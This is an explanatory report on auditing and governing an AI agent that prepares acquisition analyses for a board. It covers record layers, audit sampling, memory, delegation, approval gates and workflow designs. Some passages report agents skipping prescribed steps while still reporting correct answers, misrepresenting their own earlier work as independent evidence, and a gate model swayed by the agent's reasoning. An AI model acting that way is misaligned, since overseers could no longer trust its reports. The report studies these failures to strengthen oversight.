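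| Layer | Main reader | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| One page | Directors | The recommendation, the decisive assumptions, what would reverse it and what nobody checked |
| Working file | Finance director | Every figure with its source and formula, the assumptions register, the scenario log and the approvals |
| Full record | Internal audit | Prompts, tool calls, results, versions and hashes for every run on the question |

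Each figure on the page should link to its entry in the working file, and that entry should link to the events in the full record. A director who doubts the add-back could then open the exact clause with one click.

Somebody has to decide which assumptions are decisive, and the finance director could leave out an awkward one. A fixed rule would limit this, such as requiring the page to include every assumption for which a plausible change would cause a covenant breach. The scenario model can test each entry in the register against that rule, but people have to agree on what counts as plausible. Internal audit should write the list of unchecked items, because the finance department has an interest in keeping it short.

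For the Osmere purchase, the page might look like this:

| Item | Draft text |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Buy Osmere only if the lenders first confirm in writing that the 3m add-back counts. The finance director makes this recommendation. The agent makes none, because the deal fails the audit committee's test: after a 15% fall in EBITDA and without the add-back, leverage is 3.51 against a cap of 3.5. |
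| Decisive assumptions | Tarnbeck's EBITDA is 50m with the add-back and 47m without it. Osmere's EBITDA is 20m. Net debt stays at 200m even if earnings fall. With the add-back, the chance of a breach at next year's test is about 10%, but could be 5% or 14% depending on how much earnings vary. |
| What would reverse it | The lenders reject the add-back, or the board expects combined EBITDA to fall by more than 18%. Losing about 9% of sales would be enough to cause such a fall. |
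| Not checked | Nobody has traced Osmere's 20m beyond the seller's own document. No scenario covers the loss of Osmere's largest customer. |
| Record | Run 19, one of five on this question. The agent ran 20 scenarios, of which 6 breached the covenant. The working file lists all of them. |

The page includes no paragraph arguing for the deal because the experiments suggest that one would make directors more likely to agree without helping them find errors. It also puts the unfavourable leverage figure in the recommendation, where directors are least likely to miss it.

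A director who did the division might notice that the deal only narrowly fails the test. If net debt were 0.7m lower, leverage would be just under 3.5 and the deal would pass. A slightly lower price for Osmere could therefore change the formal result while leaving the business risk almost the same. The page helps the board see that it should spend its time on how likely a 15% fall is.

The working file could also include a case against the purchase. Birchall describes a company that makes many acquisitions, where a director asks an AI to argue against every deal. Institute of Directors New Zealand's *The AI director that never cast a vote* (2026) describes a family-owned European company that used AI to question its board's answers before two major decisions. An AI asked to oppose every deal will always produce objections, so the fact that it objects is not evidence against a particular deal.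 Its objections can still give directors questions to ask, such as what happens if Osmere's managers leave.

No experiment has tested this layout on directors. It is based on studies of other people doing simpler tasks, and a board that adopts it should test whether it works.

### Who should check, and how much

The directors are best placed to judge the assumptions, because they know the industry and have seen earlier forecasts fail, but they are not well placed to inspect tool calls. The finance director should check the working file before he signs it, but someone else must check it too. A lawyer should read the clause on add-backs. Internal audit should check the record, or an outside adviser should do it if Tarnbeck has no internal audit department.

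An auditor should calculate covenant EBITDA from the ledger and the loan agreement before she opens the paper, then compare her figure with the one in the paper. If she reads the agent's explanation first, she may be inclined to accept it, as the participants in the experiments were.

Reviewing every step is rarely practical. At five minutes per tool call, reviewing a run of 400 calls would take about 33 hours. Reviewing a random sample of 60 would take five hours but could miss rare errors.

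| Faulty tool calls among the 400 | Chance that a sample of 60 includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 5 | 56% |
| 20 | 96% |

Sampling is a good way to find a widespread fault, such as a ledger connection that often returns the wrong period. It would probably miss a single wrong query, even if the whole recommendation depended on it. Internal audit should check every figure on the directors' page and take a random sample of the rest. The page has only about a dozen figures, so checking them all takes little extra time. If the sample contains an error, the auditor should enlarge the sample or check the whole run.

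Internal audit should draw the sample after the run, and the finance department should not know in advance which calls the sample will include. The auditor can also sample whole runs over the year, including ones that never led to a board paper.

Even a careful review can't cover questions that management never brings to the board. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) analyses this problem with an economic model in which AI gives the chief executive private advice that partly replaces the board's. This reduces his incentive to share information with the directors. The result is theoretical, and its assumptions may not fit every company. At Tarnbeck, the audit committee could ask for a list of the topics on which executives had used the agent, so that it at least knew what they had been considering.

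### Records that protect directors without improving decisions

A complete, signed file could help directors defend themselves in court even if none of them thought hard about the purchase. Montagnani and Passador (2026) similarly argue that the procedural requirements of the EU's AI Act risk turning directors' oversight into a formal practice "divorced from substantive judgment". Tarnbeck's agent is probably outside the Act's high-risk rules, but a company's own forms can create the same problem.

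The experiments strengthen this objection. If explanations increase agreement with wrong advice as well as right advice, a well-explained paper could make a bad decision easier to approve. Later readers might then take reassurance from earlier signatures, even though every signatory had relied on the same explanation.

The record protects the people who sign it, but it can also be evidence against them if it shows that the directors approved the purchase even though the lenders' consent was missing. That gives them a reason to read the page, but also a reason to prefer a vague one. The company should therefore set the page's format in advance and not let the directors or the finance director change it for a particular deal.

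When reviewers sign off a paper, they can also record what they checked, for example "I read the definition of EBITDA in the loan agreement and found no written consent for the add-back." Somebody else can repeat that check, which isn't possible if the record only says "Reviewed and approved." The company can then count how often such checks lead to a changed figure, an added condition or a stopped proposal. If 30 papers in a row pass without a change, either the agent is very good or the reviewers are missing its mistakes.

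Tarnbeck could use a practice paper with deliberate errors to distinguish between these explanations. Internal audit might write a paper that includes the 3m add-back without consent, takes one figure from the wrong year and omits a scenario in which the covenant is breached. The directors would know that it was an exercise but not how many errors the paper contained. If most of them missed the add-back, the chair could change the layout and repeat the exercise with different errors. Directors would probably check the paper more carefully in an exercise than before an ordinary meeting, so a poor result would be more informative than a good one.

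## Where auditability and explainability limit the agent's autonomy

An agent that took the same steps on every question would be the easiest for Tarnbeck's internal auditor to audit, but it could find only problems that somebody had already thought of. Autonomy here means the agent's freedom to choose its steps, tools, data and helpers, and when to stop. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) instead defines autonomy by its results, as how far an agent can take a task from intent to completion with minimal intervention.

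Better records reduce the conflict between the agent's autonomy and auditability, because an auditor can use them to reconstruct what the agent did in a finished run. But the audit committee still can't know in advance what the agent will do in the next run, and someone still has to find the time to read the records.

### Steps and tools

When an agent plans freely, its path varies from run to run. In the July replays, full paths matched only about half the time. An auditor can still reconstruct and audit any run from a complete log, but she has to review each one afresh, because a review of one path doesn't cover another.

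Free planning also makes omissions harder to see. If a fixed workflow has six steps and the log shows five, the gap is obvious. When the agent plans its own steps, a reviewer has no list to check the log against and can easily miss that the agent never opened the loan agreement. Tarnbeck can avoid much of this problem by making a few steps compulsory and leaving the rest to the agent.

Steps are also harder to explain when the model chooses them. The designer of a fixed workflow can say why it includes each step, but the only stated reason for a model's choice is text the model generated, which may not reflect how it made the choice.

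The audit committee cannot approve the agent's exact steps before a run, however detailed the logging, because an agent that is free to choose its steps may choose ones that nobody predicted.

### Tests of fixed workflows

In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian tested two small models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5, on 50 invented reconciliation cases, running each model eight times on each case. Every case required the same four operations: fetching an internal record, an external record and the policy, and calculating the difference. Formatting errors spoiled one of Qwen's cases. For each of the other 99 combinations of model and case, all eight runs produced the same decision, final text and tool calls, including the arguments and results.

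The fixed workflow may not explain the difference from the agents in the July replays. Those agents used other models, which their vendors hosted and which reasoned before answering. They also had different tasks, with more tools and more free text in the arguments.

In older runs from the same paper, Qwen 3.5 and a Gemma 4 model worked through 100 cases without a fixed workflow. Qwen still made the same decisions and called the same tools in the same order every time, and Gemma's agreement on tool order was 99.8%. Those logs contain only tool names, so the arguments may have varied. Even so, these models might also have repeated themselves in the reconciliation cases without a fixed workflow. The 99 groups therefore show that a fixed workflow can repeat exactly, but they don't show how much of the repetition came from fixing it.

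Schabert and Peters (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *One Step at a Time* by giving the same four models the same written business procedures in two ways. The models received either the whole procedure at the start or one step at a time from a server that released the next step only after the model had reported on the last. The study covered 15,475 runs in 13 areas of work, such as classifying dangerous goods.

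| Model | Followed the procedure when given it whole | Followed it when given one step at a time | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% | 95% | +2.3 points (possibly chance) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 97% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% | 99% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% | 99% | −3.8 points |

The stepwise version nearly eliminated correct answers reached without following the procedure. In a task that involved verifying a business's details, 31% to 49% of correct answers, depending on the model, came from runs that skipped more than half of the expected tools. With stepwise delivery, the share fell to between 0% and 8%. Tarnbeck's agent would be skipping steps in a similar way if it reported the right covenant cap without opening the loan agreement.

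In return, the three more capable models lost a few points of accuracy, and runs cost two to three times as much. The losses were largest in procedures with many branches, where a model given only the current step can't plan for later ones. In video classification, the share of runs that both followed the procedure and gave the right answer fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points. An acquisition analysis also has many branches, because what the agent should check next depends on what it finds in the loan agreement.

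A fixed procedure also repeats its designer's mistakes. Schabert and Peters excluded a warehouse task because a faulty barcode tool made the prescribed procedure give wrong results in 41% of cases. Agents that had the whole procedure scored higher on the task by bypassing the tool. If Tarnbeck's workflow always added back restructuring costs, every paper it produced would contain the same error.

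The table's adherence figures are generous because a run counted as following the procedure if it called at least half of the expected tools. When the test required all of them, stepwise delivery slightly reduced adherence for GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5. Schabert, who works for Amazon Web Services, and Peters had also corrected some procedures using records that only the stepwise version produced, which may have favoured that version.

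### Live data

Suppose the agent searches the web for forecasts of pump demand and reads one from a trade association. By November the association may have replaced the page. Tarnbeck can keep dated copies of its own ledger but not of the whole web. *DR³-Eval* (2026), a paper on testing research agents, describes such changes to the web as uncontrollable.

The harness can save each page as the agent received it, along with the search query and the list of results. Khatchadourian and Franco did this for company filings by recording the version of the document collection and the passages that each run used, so that somebody could replay the run after the documents had changed. Saved pages preserve the evidence for the original run, but they can't fully support a rerun of an agent that uses the live web, because the agent may follow a different link to a page that the harness didn't save.

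Some products don't even provide the original evidence. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, provides only the addresses of the pages it visited and summaries of what it retrieved. Tongyi Deep Research, which is publicly available, provides its queries, pages, intermediate summaries and reasoning. An auditor who has only a summary can't tell whether it misstates the forecast. Tarnbeck could avoid this by fetching the pages with its own harness.

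### Memory

Run 34 took the covenant cap from a saved note instead of the loan agreement. To check the note, an auditor has to find the run that wrote it. That run may have relied on an older note, so auditing one run can require auditing several.

The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists what a company needs to know about each note in an agent's memory: its source, how the agent retrieved it, when it was valid, which other notes contradict it and what it later influenced. Agents benefit from compact notes, but these leave little room for such details. According to another survey, *Always-On Agents* (2026), sources are usually lost first when an agent condenses its memory. For example, the agent might condense three entries that each cite a clause and a date into "the cap is 3.5".

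An agent can also mistake its own work for independent evidence. *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes an agent that assesses requests to connect to a power grid. The agent presented simulations from earlier in the same conversation as "historical studies", so its developers added a warning to the saved results and told the agent to prefer fresh simulations. At Tarnbeck, a leverage figure of 3.36 from run 17 could reappear in run 19 as "consistent with previous analysis", and a director might mistake the repeated figure for a second calculation.

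An agent's note can be wrong even if every fact behind it is true. Suppose the lenders accepted an add-back for a factory fire in 2024, and Tarnbeck later spent 3m on restructuring. A note that "the lenders accept add-backs for restructuring" doesn't follow from those facts. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) examines such errors and recommends checking a note when the agent writes it. It also warns that the sources attached to a valid note may omit some of the evidence for it.

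Better recording solves most of these problems. The harness can log which notes were in the prompt at each step. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes keeping the identifiers of those notes even after the agent has discarded the notes. If a note turned out to be wrong, the auditor could then list every board paper it might have affected. Tarnbeck could also start every board run with an empty memory, but the agent would then lose useful notes, such as the treasurer's correction to last quarter's debt figure.

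If a note contains personal information about an Osmere employee, the company may still have to delete it, but a tamper-evident log is designed to prevent deletion. *Always-On Agents* found no accepted way to reconcile the two. Tarnbeck can reduce the problem by keeping personal information out of the agent's memory.

### Helpers

An agent may pass part of its task to another agent. In an example from Nian and colleagues, agent A delegates a task to agent B, which selects a third party's add-on and uses it to fetch sensitive data. The log records B's request for the data, but not that A started the task or that B chose the add-on. If both agents run in Tarnbeck's harness, this can be fixed by recording the original run number, the instruction, the name of the agent that issued it and the receiving agent's answer for each delegated task.

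When the helper belongs to another company, the rest of the record may be in a log that Tarnbeck has no right to see. Nian and colleagues list as an open problem how companies that each hold part of the record could reach a joint verdict. Tarnbeck can ask for access in the contract. Without access, it should treat the helper's answer like a consultant's report and name an employee responsible for accepting it.

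Even complete logs can leave it unclear who is responsible for an error. Suppose one helper lists Osmere's customers by legal entity, another adds up the sales to each, and the main agent reports that no customer accounts for more than 15% of sales. Three of the entities belong to the same group, which buys 40% of Osmere's valves. Each helper did what its instructions required, and the error came from combining their work. The log can show how this happened, but Tarnbeck has to decide who is responsible for it, and should do so before the run, for example by making the finance director answerable for every helper the agent uses.

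### The stopping point

An agent that decides for itself when to stop might make 4,000 tool calls instead of 400. Reviewing them all would take an auditor about 333 hours, or eight working weeks, instead of 33 hours. More detailed records make the review even longer.

The links from each figure to its source shorten the auditor's work, but they don't lead to evidence the agent read and then left out of the paper. If in call 2,611 the agent opened a letter in which the lenders had refused an earlier add-back, and the paper doesn't mention the letter, the auditor could check every figure without finding it. A program can list the documents that the agent opened without citing, but somebody still has to read them.

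The agent might also stop too early, perhaps as soon as a result looks favourable. The harness should therefore record why each run ended and prevent the agent from finishing a board paper until it has completed the compulsory checks.

Many companies keep runs short. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed developers whose agents were in use or on trial, and found that 68% of these agents took at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. A person can follow 10 steps as they happen but couldn't follow 4,000.

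### Approval gates

A company can also let the agent plan freely but require approval before certain actions. In a banking study in *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian tested this approach with a model, not a person, giving the approval. An agent based on DeepSeek v4.1 Flash handled requests from simulated bank customers and needed approval whenever it tried to change something, such as a customer's record.

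All three versions of the system used ordinary software to check the form of each proposed change, for example whether its arguments were valid. The first version had no other check. The second also used DeepSeek to decide whether to allow the change, block it or send it for review. The third used Jev, a specialised model that picks a category and gives probabilities, to make the same decision. "Review" stopped the action just as "block" did, without involving a person. The agent could then make up to two more proposals before a third refusal ended the run.

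Of the study's 1,080 scheduled runs, 1,033 had a known outcome. In the main part, each version attempted each of the 90 tasks three times.

| Version | Completed | Failed | Unknown | Scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural checks only | 121 | 139 | 10 | 270 |
| With DeepSeek as the gate | 81 | 182 | 7 | 270 |
| With Jev as the gate | 70 | 193 | 7 | 270 |

The unknown outcomes can't change this order. Even if all seven of DeepSeek's unknown outcomes had been successes, its total would be 88, below 121. Jev's total would be at most 77, still below DeepSeek's 81 known successes.

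These results describe the runs that took place and do not support a general conclusion about gates. Khatchadourian's planned statistical test compared the two gates and required every outcome for all 90 tasks, but 13 tasks were missing outcomes. The plan allowed tests against the version without a gate only if that test found a difference. The versions also differed in several ways, including the model, how its answers were handled and what happened after a refusal.

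A size limit caused many of the refusals. If the material for a decision exceeded 90,000 bytes, the software refused the action without asking the gate model. With DeepSeek as the gate, 71 runs ended after three refusals, and in 67 of them the size limit had caused every refusal. With Jev as the gate, 108 runs ended this way, and the size limit had caused every refusal in 57. Many of the lost tasks are therefore weak evidence about the gates' judgement. Nobody independently assessed whether the refused actions were correct, so some refusals may have prevented mistakes.

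A separate test measured how well the gates judged 108 invented situations with clear rules. DeepSeek gave the right verdict in 82.6% of its usable answers and Jev in 54.5%, although Jev was more consistent when asked the same question again. When the evidence needed for approval was missing, Jev approved the action in 36 of 108 answers, compared with 6 of 107 for DeepSeek.

The agent's own reasons may also have influenced Jev. In one selected banking task, where a referral offer had expired, Jev still approved the referral in 18 of 20 requests that included the agent's reasoning and in one of 20 that didn't. Removing the reasoning also shortened the input, which may have affected the result. The result is still a good reason to show Tarnbeck's approvers the evidence before the agent's argument.

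The banking gates did not restrict what the agent could read. Tarnbeck's agent only reads and drafts, so its gates would have to apply at other points, such as before it uses an outside helper or puts a new assumption in the paper.

### Four designs for the Osmere analysis

Tarnbeck could build its agent in four ways:

- **A fixed workflow.** The agent fetches the earnings and the covenant clause, calculates leverage, runs a set list of scenarios and drafts the paper.
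- **Free exploration, then fixed recomputation.** The agent looks for problems wherever it likes, but a fixed program recalculates every figure before it enters the paper.
- **A free agent with approval gates.** The agent plans its own work, and an employee approves certain steps.
- **A free agent with logging only.** The agent plans its own work and drafts the paper, while the harness records everything.

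Suppose nobody has asked about Osmere's dependence on a few customers. Osmere sells 75m euros of valves a year, and one group buys 40% of them through three subsidiaries. If the group left after the takeover, Osmere would lose 30m of sales. At 40 cents of EBITDA per euro of sales, the combined EBITDA would fall by 12m:

leverage with the add-back = 200 / (70 − 12) = 3.45

leverage without it = 200 / (67 − 12) = 3.64

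The covenant would hold only if the lenders accepted the add-back.

| Design | What an auditor can replay | What the company can explain | What happens to the customer risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | The whole sequence, from saved tool results, though the prose may vary | Every step, even before the run | The agent misses it unless it is on the list |
| Exploration, then recomputation | The calculations exactly, but the exploration mainly by rereading | How the program produced each figure, but not always why the agent looked where it did | The agent may find it, and the program tests its effect |
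| Approval gates | The calculations in saved code, while the approvals and the agent's choices can only be reread | Who allowed each gated step, and on what evidence | The agent may find it, unless an approver refuses access to the customer data |
| Logging only | The calculations in saved code, but a frozen rerun may stop at a new request | What happened, once a specialist has read the log | The agent may find it, but nobody has to check the finding before the vote |

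The fixed workflow is the easiest to audit, but it could log every step perfectly and still produce an incomplete analysis. Its general scenario, a 15% fall in EBITDA, leaves EBITDA at 59.5m. Losing this one group would leave only 58m, but the directors wouldn't learn that from the paper.

An agent that is free to choose its own steps won't necessarily look at the customer list either. Suppose it does so in 60% of its runs. A single run would then miss the problem 40% of the time, but three independent runs would all miss it only about 6% of the time (0.4³). Runs of the same model probably share some blind spots, so the true figure would be higher. Variation between runs is therefore useful for finding problems, even though it makes the auditor's work harder.

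Approval gates let a person stop the agent before it takes an expensive or improper action. But the approver sees only what the agent proposes, so a check the agent omits never comes up for approval. Thirty approvals at two minutes each would take an hour, and an approver who finds no problem in the first 25 may not read the rest carefully.

Logging alone slows the agent least, adding only milliseconds to a call. But any error in the agent's work reaches the board before an auditor has read the log.

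For an acquisition, free exploration followed by recomputation seems the best of the four. It would work like this:

1. The agent explores saved copies of the documents and lists its findings, with the file and page for each.
2. An employee reviews the list and takes responsibility for any assumptions, such as the 40 cents of lost EBITDA per euro of sales.
3. A fixed program takes the figures from the saved files and recalculates leverage with and without the add-back.
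4. The harness puts the results in the paper and lists any findings that the employee rejected.

*From Prompts to Contracts* (Ahn and Kim, 2026) provides some support for putting the rules in code. Ahn and Kim built an agent that answered questions about 25 listed Korean companies. Using the same model, they compared rules in the prompt with rules that the harness enforced. With the prompt alone, some answers contained prohibited recommendation language or internal working data. The harness blocked all of these violations in the test scenarios. The experiment didn't test whether free exploration finds more problems, and none of the studies described here compares all four designs.

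Recomputation also can't recover a problem that the exploration missed. Tarnbeck should therefore keep a fixed list of compulsory checks alongside the free search.

### Repeatability or wider delegation

Some researchers would accept a less capable model to get repeatable results. Khatchadourian and Franco say their case for determinism rests on governance rather than performance. Their evidence that small models are more repeatable is weak, but the argument doesn't depend on it. If a procedure always runs the same way, the audit committee can approve it in advance, an auditor can test it thoroughly once, and any later change is easy to notice. The company also learns the procedure's weaknesses. A more capable agent that works differently each time may make fewer mistakes, but they will be harder to anticipate.

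In Schabert and Peters's experiment, repeatability lowered scores by 2.5 to 4.7 points, which suggests that the loss can be modest. But the tasks had a known procedure and a known right answer, whereas part of the task in an acquisition is to work out what to ask.

Nian and colleagues argue instead for good records. They call auditability a foundation for responsible deployment and reject the idea that it is a burden on building agents. In their view, even a system that blocks harmful actions needs records to explain what it blocked and trace what it allowed. Companies already delegate to human analysts on similar terms. Tarnbeck wouldn't script an analyst's every hour in the data room, but it would expect her to keep working papers that someone else could check.

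Delegating work to an agent is partly comparable to delegating it to a human analyst. A manager can question an analyst about her choices before the vote, but an agent's log is useful only if someone has time to read it. Records make wider delegation defensible when somebody checks them before the board relies on the result.

*Corporate Language Model (CLM)* (2026) describes a choice between fixed playbooks that can't adapt and live agents that can't be audited, and proposes its own architecture as the solution. The claim about live agents is too strong. The paper states that an agent's path typically can't be recovered afterwards, but that is true only if the harness didn't save it.

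In practice, most companies limit their agents' autonomy. Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and found that 16 used predefined workflows. Only one let its agent explore without constraints, in an isolated environment with strict automated checks. The teams' main concern was reliability. In the accompanying survey, 38% of developers ranked technical performance as their top priority, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance, so these figures don't show that auditors demanded the restrictions. They also date from 2025, and models have improved considerably since.

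*The Stochastic Gap* (2026) proposes using a company's event logs to decide which parts of a workflow have enough history to justify autonomy. Tarnbeck has years of records on routine covenant tests but may never have bought a company, so its agent would get the most freedom in routine work, where it needs freedom least. How much autonomy the agent gets should also depend on the harm it could do. An agent that can only read documents and suggest findings can do limited damage if people and a fixed program check each finding before it reaches the board.

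Tarnbeck could therefore use a fixed workflow for its regular covenant tests and let the agent explore when analysing an acquisition. If the agent discovers that Osmere depends on one customer, the finance department can add customer concentration to the compulsory checks for the next purchase. An auditor would then notice if a later run omitted that check.
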